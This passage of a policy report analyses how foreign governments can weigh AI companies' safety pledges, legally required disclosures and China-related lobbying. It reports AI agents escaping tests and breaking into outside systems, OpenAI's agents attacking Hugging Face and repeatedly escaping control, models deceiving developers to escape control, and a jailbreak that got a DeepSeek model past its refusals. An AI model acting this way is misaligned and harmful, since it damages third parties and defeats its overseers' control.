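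If Beijing is behind a company's restraint, that restraint is better evidence of Chinese policy than an independent firm's decision would be, but a foreign reader can use this evidence only if they know Beijing was involved. The Chinese government has not promised other states that its companies will keep the China AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments, or that its own agencies will follow them.

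### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is the closest any government has come to adopting its companies' pledge. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. President Trump signed the accord with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX), and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

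The text of the pledge came from the industry. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed.

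The Accord calls for four layers of control. During training and deployment, a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. An independent committee of the board should receive all of their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

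The wording on hacking is the most revealing for a foreign government. Companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." This addresses the summer's accidents, when models escaped from tests and broke into real systems. If an American intelligence agency told a model to break into a foreign network, the intrusion would be intended, so the company would not have broken its promise.

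The original text set no dates, but the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee's deadline is softer, because each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

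Foreign observers may be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but probably not what the auditors find. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they report to the company's board rather than the public. Anthropic and OpenAI also have little to do to meet the hiring deadline, since they already had outside assessors at work. SpaceX, whose xAI division received an F in the AI Safety Index, has more to do.

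The Accord remains voluntary, with no regulatory requirements or penalties, and only suggests that the measures may eventually be worth turning into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a way to make self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and also sees it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

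American commentators disagree about whether that is enough. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes a path toward an industry standard but notes that it leaves questions open. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection matters more abroad, because an American who thinks a company has set its standards too low can press Congress for a law, while a foreign government has to accept the standards as they are.

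Trump's signature makes the Accord different from earlier pledges. "I signed it as president," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. A president has the authority to bind the United States with a public statement, so the French declarations of 1974 are a fair comparison.

| | French statements, 1974 | White House Accord, 2026 |
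|---|---|---|
| Who made the commitment | The president and his ministers | Six companies, with the president's signature |
| Whose conduct it limits | France's | The companies' |
| What it rules out | Atmospheric nuclear tests after the 1974 series | Little that is specific, since companies set their own standards |
| Intention to be bound | The Court inferred it from the statements and their context | Trump called the text "morally binding" |
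| Who could rely on it | Every state | The text makes no promise to other states |

The Accord is weaker in this comparison mainly because the United States promised nothing about its own behavior. Even a court willing to treat Trump's signature as a binding declaration would find no American obligation to enforce. The signature is also closer to endorsement than to adoption under article 11, because Trump praised the companies for policing themselves but did not take over their duties.

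The Accord may still have some political value, because a White House that wanted a signatory to dismiss its auditor would now be undermining a document that bears the president's name. But foreign governments should not count on embarrassment to restrain the White House much. They will have noticed that the task force following up the Accord is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose agencies are among the most likely users of the abilities that the auditors are supposed to check.

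### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On September 23, six days before the signing, the heads of two American AI companies had asked governments for much more. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Amodei wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

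Altman and Amodei's own government had opposed global governance of AI before they spoke. In February, the US delegation at a summit in New Delhi argued for rejecting it, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In the week of the Council meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The day after Altman and Amodei spoke, he wrote that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

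Because the two executives contradicted their president, foreign diplomats had little reason to suspect that Washington had written their speeches. This made the speeches more credible as evidence of what the companies wanted, but less useful for predicting what the United States would do. A speech that matched official policy would have been a better guide to U.S. actions, but listeners could not have told whether the company believed it.

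However, the executives were not speaking against their commercial interests. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet requirements for extensive testing and verification. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. The companies' offers to pause together have the same gap as the speeches, because only governments could verify a pause across borders.

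In private, the administration was less hostile to rules than Trump sounded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. This resembled part of what Amodei had requested, but an American official had now proposed it to a Chinese one. If the two governments agree to it, China will have a promise from the US government rather than from a company in San Francisco, though the US government will still depend on companies to report accidents in their laboratories.

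## Disclosures required by law compared with voluntary ones

Until recently, few laws required AI companies to report accidents in their laboratories, even to their own governments. The European Union and California now require developers of the most advanced models to report some of what they know, and New York will follow in January 2027. China has required filings of a different kind since 2023.

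### What a legal duty changes

If the law requires a system card, a company that lies in it risks a fine as well as its reputation, and officials may be able to demand the test records behind it.

A legal duty to disclose also makes silence more informative. In a hypothetical case, a foreign government sees a 20% chance that a developer had a serious accident last quarter. If companies voluntarily disclose 30% of such accidents, hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to about 15%. If the law gets them to report 90%, hearing nothing lowers it to about 2%. This works only if the government would have seen the report. When companies report to a regulator that keeps the information confidential, the foreign government hears nothing either way, and its estimate should stay near 20%.

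Legal requirements also make reports easier to compare, because a company can no longer skip an awkward subject. California requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models used only inside the company, but it lets each company set its own thresholds.

When frameworks were voluntary, publishing one showed unusual care and distinguished a company from competitors that had none. The drawback of requiring them by law is that a framework then mainly shows that the company obeys the law. A foreign reader has to look for what the company does beyond the legal minimum, which includes much of the detail in OpenAI's Astra card.

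A law requiring disclosure is better evidence about a government than any company document, because the government itself passed it. The law shows that legislators take the danger seriously enough to burden their own industry, and it stays in force when a company changes its leaders or policies. But it is evidence only about the government that passed it, so a California law is not evidence about the federal government, which controls the US military.

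### The EU's AI Act

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains to Chinese business readers that the AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The company must keep technical documentation ready for the EU's AI Office, inform businesses that build on the model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

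A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still show compliance another way.

Foreign governments see little of this material. Under the Code, signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. EU officials who receive the full versions must keep them confidential.

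The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models and order changes. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine based on that revenue would be about $390 million.

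The Commission may not be able to use these powers well. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

### California, New York and the federal government

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. All of them must publish a short report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

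The information a rival state would most like to have goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, large developers normally send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which may include unannounced ones. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California exempts these reports from its public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments.

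From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. A ministry in Beijing might learn, for example, that there had been four incidents, but not whether one company was responsible for all of them.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. That description is more helpful to a foreign reader than an unmarked gap.

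The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. OpenAI would have earned that much in about 40 minutes in 2025. Fines for several violations could add up, but the fine for a single false statement is far too small to deter a company of that size. A lawsuit that forces it to hand over internal records would be a stronger deterrent.

When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The heaviest duties will fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in California. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes additional rules on incidents and on disclosing who owns a developer. A new office in the state's Department of Financial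 Services will be able to write further rules.

New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which was written before the final amendments. The version that legislators passed in 2025 allowed redactions for trade secrets, public safety and privacy, among other reasons. The amendments of March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

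Congress tried and failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," as Mondaq reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, advised California on how to implement it.

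SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In principle, a Pentagon contract could therefore remove a disclosure duty, and foreign readers might never learn of it.

### The first enforcement tests

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by a model at that risk level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

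OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said it needed those safeguards only if a model had both High cyber risk and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had only proxy tests for autonomy, not a definitive one. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

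The law exposed OpenAI to a fine in a dispute that would otherwise have threatened only its reputation. But the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by its own rule. A foreign government relying on the framework would also have had to guess what the rule meant, and might have guessed wrong.

Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in several accidents. The EU's AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies, and developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

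Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to the two companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is some of the best available evidence on how voluntary and mandatory disclosure compare, because even a friendly government with experts on its staff decided it needed legal powers to learn more. A rival government has more reason to doubt voluntary disclosures and no legal power to demand more information.

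However, the Commission may not have the authority it needs. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, perhaps because at least some of the models involved were experimental and the Act's duties depend on offering a model in the EU. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was more confident, saying in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was still asking questions (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

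California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to Bonta, OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The other targets allegedly included foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

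This information goes well beyond what a foreign government could learn from a system card, but it took an investigation to obtain it. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

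The suit's front page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53, the state's main AI safety law. One likely reason is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An AI model could therefore break into a real company without its developer having to report it under SB 53.

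### China's filings, ethics reviews and Framework 3.0

Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company describes its training data and submits test results, many of them about politically forbidden content. The CAC publishes lists of registered services but not the test results, so a foreign ministry can check whether a chatbot is registered but not how well it resists misuse by hackers. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so the filings provide no information about secret or military projects.

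China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring. It also raises the maximum fine for the most serious network security violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. The AI article requires no particular disclosure from companies.

On April 2, 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued ethics review measures for AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review projects before they start, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Some high-risk projects need a further expert review. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit," but the final version dropped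 that exception.

These reviews could be more useful than the CAC filings because they take place during research, before a product exists. But the results go to committees and expert panels, and foreigners have no regular way to see them. Organizations may pay an outside center to do a review, though the same center can't do both reviews of one project. CAICT, the state think tank behind many of China's voluntary AI commitments, is considering opening such a center.

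China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the document that foreigners can read most easily, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law. TC260, one of China's most important AI standards bodies, issued version 3.0 in September 2026. The earlier versions, from 2024 and 2025, were guidance without penalties and came with English translations. AI Safety in China covered version 3.0 on September 23 as a clue to Chinese thinking before Xi Jinping met Trump. The framework can show which dangers Chinese officials and experts take seriously. It becomes more important if TC260 turns its ideas into standards that regulators use, and the committee has already proposed eight standards for AI agents.

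China has no comprehensive AI law combining these duties. Legal scholars have proposed at least three versions, but articles in state media in April argued against passing one yet.

The EU's AI Act could also require a Chinese developer to disclose information if it offers its model in the EU. A developer that publishes its model's weights is excused from some of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. When the first requests for information went out, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), so outsiders can't tell whether any were Chinese. The first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

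If a company such as Z.ai did answer the AI Office, European officials would have information about a Chinese model and the legal powers to check it. Confidentiality rules would limit what they could share with Washington. Even so, this would be an unusual case of a Chinese company answering to a foreign regulator about safety.

### Reasons for foreign governments to discount legal disclosures

SB 53 may encourage companies to promise less. It penalizes a company for breaking its own framework but lets the company write and revise that framework, if it publishes any major change with a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against specific promises. Nolan reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks the law requires very little because a company can choose and revise its own safety plan, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about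 it. The law also excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. An honest mistake should not lead to a fine, but this exception makes misleading risk assessments harder to punish.

Exemptions for national security matter even more abroad, because they leave out the uses that most worry a rival state. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. A company could comply fully with both laws while an intelligence agency used its model for hacking.

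American courts could also strike down some of the duties. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content, because those parts probably violated the companies' free speech rights by compelling them to speak. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, on disclosing training data, which it calls a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A duty to report test results is probably easier to defend than a duty to explain content policies, because test results are facts, but companies could still object to having to describe their own products as catastrophic risks.

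Finally, a foreign government may suspect that regulators favor their own country's companies. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field and don't show bias, but a Chinese official could easily read them as evidence of it. In China, the regulator and the developers answer to the same ruling party, so American officials have at least as much reason for suspicion.

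California's suit is good evidence that its officials don't simply protect local companies. The EU has little reason to flatter frontier developers, since most of them are foreign to it. A Chinese official might trust a European finding about OpenAI more than an American one, though OpenAI could object that Brussels is harder on American companies than on Mistral. But the EU can't speak for the US government, and its findings about OpenAI would reveal little about American military plans.

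The table compares the regimes as they stood in December 2026, from the viewpoint of a foreign government outside the jurisdiction.

| Regime | Binding in December 2026? | What the foreign government can see | What only officials or reviewers see | Main weakness as reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding, while the Code is voluntary | Summaries of training data, and some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Technical documentation, full model reports and incident reports | The EU is not the home state of most frontier developers |
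| California's SB 53 | Yes | Frameworks and model reports, plus anonymized incident information from 2027 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Small fines, and no control over federal agencies |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Frameworks and risk documents, once it is in force | Incident reports, once it is in force | Untested, and open to federal challenge |
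| China's filings with the CAC | Yes | Lists of registered services | Security assessments and test results | Covers only public services and focuses heavily on content |
| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | Yes | The text of the law | Companies' dealings with regulators | Its AI article requires no specific disclosure |
| China's ethics review measures | Yes | The text of the rules | Project reviews | No regular way to see the results |
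| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | The framework itself | No required reports | Companies can ignore it |

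## Companies' advocacy on US–China rivalry as a contrary signal

A legal duty can make a system card more truthful, but the company can still lobby. OpenAI and Anthropic publish evidence that they are careful with their models, but they also urge Washington to stay well ahead of China. Officials in Beijing can read both and have some good reasons to give more weight to the lobbying.

### Why the lobbying may count for more

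Safety evidence and lobbying can be consistent, because a developer can sincerely both fear losing control of its models and want its own country to build them first. But a system card only describes how one company handles one model, while lobbying shows what the company wants its government to do to the rival country.

Lobbying can also change what the home state does, which a company's own caution usually can't. If the US government tightens chip controls on a developer's advice, Chinese laboratories lose computing power even if the developer's system cards are honest.

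Companies have sometimes given up more to support their stance on the rivalry than to be transparent. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving any company that is more than 50% owned by firms based in China or in other countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. By the usual test for costly signals, this loss is strong evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China, and it is far larger than the cost of publishing a system card.

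Lobbying can make a safety warning less convincing even if the warning is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese analyst sees a 30% chance that a developer really believes its technology is dangerous. A developer that believes this has an 80% chance of issuing a public warning, and one that doesn't has a 20% chance. A warning then raises the analyst's estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. But if warnings also help to win restrictions on Chinese competitors, an unworried developer might have a 50% chance of issuing one, and the same warning would raise the estimate to only 41%.

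### A paper published during the Beijing summit

Anthropic has long treated safety and American leadership as parts of one program. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic wanted the next summit to focus on "the need for democracies to keep the lead" as well as on AI's risks. Amodei's January 2026 essay, as summarized by Semafor, also listed chip controls on China alongside safety research and transparency rules.

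On May 13, 2026, President Trump arrived in Beijing for the first visit by a US president in nine years. The next day, during the summit, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic wants, Washington tightens chip controls, stops Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models and promotes American AI abroad, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

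Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but it thinks they are most likely to succeed "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage." It also expects a commanding lead to give Washington "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing." An official in Beijing could reasonably read this as inviting China to negotiate from a weaker position.

The paper also uses safety disclosure as an argument in the rivalry. It says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that in a US government test using a well-known jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for American models. The criticism may be fair, but it gives Chinese developers a poor incentive to publish. A laboratory that publishes a bad result can expect American lobbyists to cite it in favor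 of restricting the laboratory's access to chips, though they can also cite a failure to publish.

Anthropic also warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to the US government, whose security officials wanted Mythos.

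The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing of Anthropic's paper on chip controls "no coincidence." The timing was awkward because the two governments agreed at the summit to restart an official AI dialogue that had met only once, in 2024. Reuters also reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies. But a paper on chip controls was likely to appear while Washington was deciding on chip sales, so the date doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to spoil the talks.

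Fudan University's analysis *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) lists the paper alongside a White House memorandum and a bill in Congress as examples of US domestic pressure for tighter controls. It evidently treats the company as part of the American policy debate about China, and doesn't mention the paper's sentences supporting safety talks.

### A call for a slowdown that includes China

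On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must make models more capable at a slower pace, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe in such an attack. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible," while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

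*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asks Washington in his essay to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China." He wants a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad, and predicts that these measures would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years."

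China's foreign ministry replied on September 14. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and said that all parties should work together on AI (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

The state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" "packed with containment provisions targeting China" in an editorial. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial also argued that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development," which is one of Amodei's own main fears.

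Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) also changed Amodei's meaning by shortening a quotation. It reports that he described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities," but his original sentence calls China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities," which ranks it first only among autocracies. The shortened quotation drops the insult and makes Amodei appear to concede that China leads the world.

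It is less clear whether the Chinese government treated the essay as American policy. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But the Associated Press story carried by ABC7 connects the ministry's remarks to a US security advisory, issued a few days before the essay, about Chinese companies copying American models. If that is right, the ministry was responding to the US government, not Anthropic.

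Besides the charge of a new Cold War, the essay faces a simpler, practical objection about chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to frontier computing. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that some analysts think the controls already amount to a slowdown forced on China alone. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, adds that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set the standards.

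### The argument that a lead makes room for safety

Anthropic doesn't see its safety work and its lobbying as conflicting. In the May paper, it argues that when rivals are close, companies release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argues that a country with a secure lead can slow down without falling behind. Anthropic also fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI would automate surveillance and repression, and that China's military would quickly use new AI capabilities.

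Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and Anthropic wants a lead of about that length. But if the United States slows down for 18 months to work on safety while China continues at full speed, it loses an 18-month lead, along with the deterrence and leverage predicted in the paper. Amodei's answer is to slow China down at the same time with chip controls, which is the part China objects to.

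A lead also does little to reassure the country that is behind. Beijing would have to trust Washington to use the extra time for safety rather than for weapons or a still larger lead. Embedded evaluators could provide some evidence of how companies used that time, but not of how the US military used it.

The political scientist Jeff Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer. Ding cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that adding competitors to a race reduces the danger under some conditions. That result is about the number of competitors, not the size of the lead, so it only partly answers Anthropic. Ding's stronger point is that chip controls are likely to undermine cooperation, especially if states later want to use features built into chips to verify an agreement. Ding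 allows that the controls may still be justified but thinks Anthropic should have acknowledged this drawback.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would reverse the order by having the United States pause first, partly to "signal seriousness to China," and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume, and try to slow China down, only if the talks failed. Lifland thinks the pause should come first because making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead could provide. Such a pause would be a costly signal of the kind Kydd described.

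Amodei rejects a pause. He returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Lifland quotes his insistence that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

Domestic politics may explain some of this. Trump dismissed the September essay's call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins." Although the plan demanded chip controls, it still drew an attack headlined *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy 2026). A proposal without those demands would have met even more opposition in Washington. But concessions to American hawks, such as chip controls, make a slowdown less acceptable to Beijing.

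### OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Z.ai

OpenAI had used similar language in March 2025, in a submission to the White House on the administration's planned AI strategy. The submission called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available." It compared the risk of relying on DeepSeek to that of relying on Huawei, and warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. It presented the competition as one between "democratic AI" and China's authoritarian version. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law, but OpenAI offered little evidence that the state actually controlled the company.

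OpenAI also cited the rivalry with China when it asked for federal relief from the many AI bills in state legislatures. Laws such as California's SB 53 give foreign governments some of their best information about American developers, so OpenAI was seeking to limit the kind of law that could make its own disclosures more believable in China. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

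By September 2026 the two companies held similar general positions. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that both restrict access in China and call protecting America's lead a matter of national security, while asking for cooperation with China on safety.

Nvidia lobbies in the other direction. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure in 2025 and has argued that America does better if Chinese developers depend on American technology. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this, since China's share of its revenue has reportedly fallen from over 20% to about 5%. But this lobbying hasn't earned much trust from Chinese officials. According to the Fudan analysis, they worry about tampering and back doors in American chips, and are reluctant to build important systems with chips whose supply Washington can cut off. Nvidia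 had delivered none of the newly approved H200s when the analysis appeared in late May.

In 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models, writing that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal them anyway. Chinese developers could download, study and build on Meta's Llama models, and so learn more about them than they could from a system card. Yet Meta also presented openness as a way to compete, telling the White House in 2025 that open models were essential for beating China.

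After the order that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Z.ai published a manifesto for open models. The order made a strong case for open models, because no government can switch off a model that people already run on their own computers. American officials have as much reason to discount the manifesto as Chinese officials have to discount Anthropic's paper. Open weights bring Z.ai users and publicity, and Anthropic warns that cheap Chinese models will give Beijing influence over the countries that adopt them.

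All five companies recommend policies that suit their business. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is the clearest exception, because it cost the company sales.

### Whether open rivalry makes admissions more believable

A company's hostility toward China may make its admissions more credible to Chinese officials. A company that wanted to falsely reassure Beijing would be unlikely to publish a plan to slow China down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China." When he admits that his company's models have misbehaved, Chinese officials have little reason to suspect that he is trying to please them.

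This argument works for specific and embarrassing facts. Anthropic's reports that its models broke into real systems are not evidence that China should have fewer chips. Neither is a passage in Amodei's January essay, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), where he lists AI companies as a major risk, just after authoritarian governments, and calls it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to do so.

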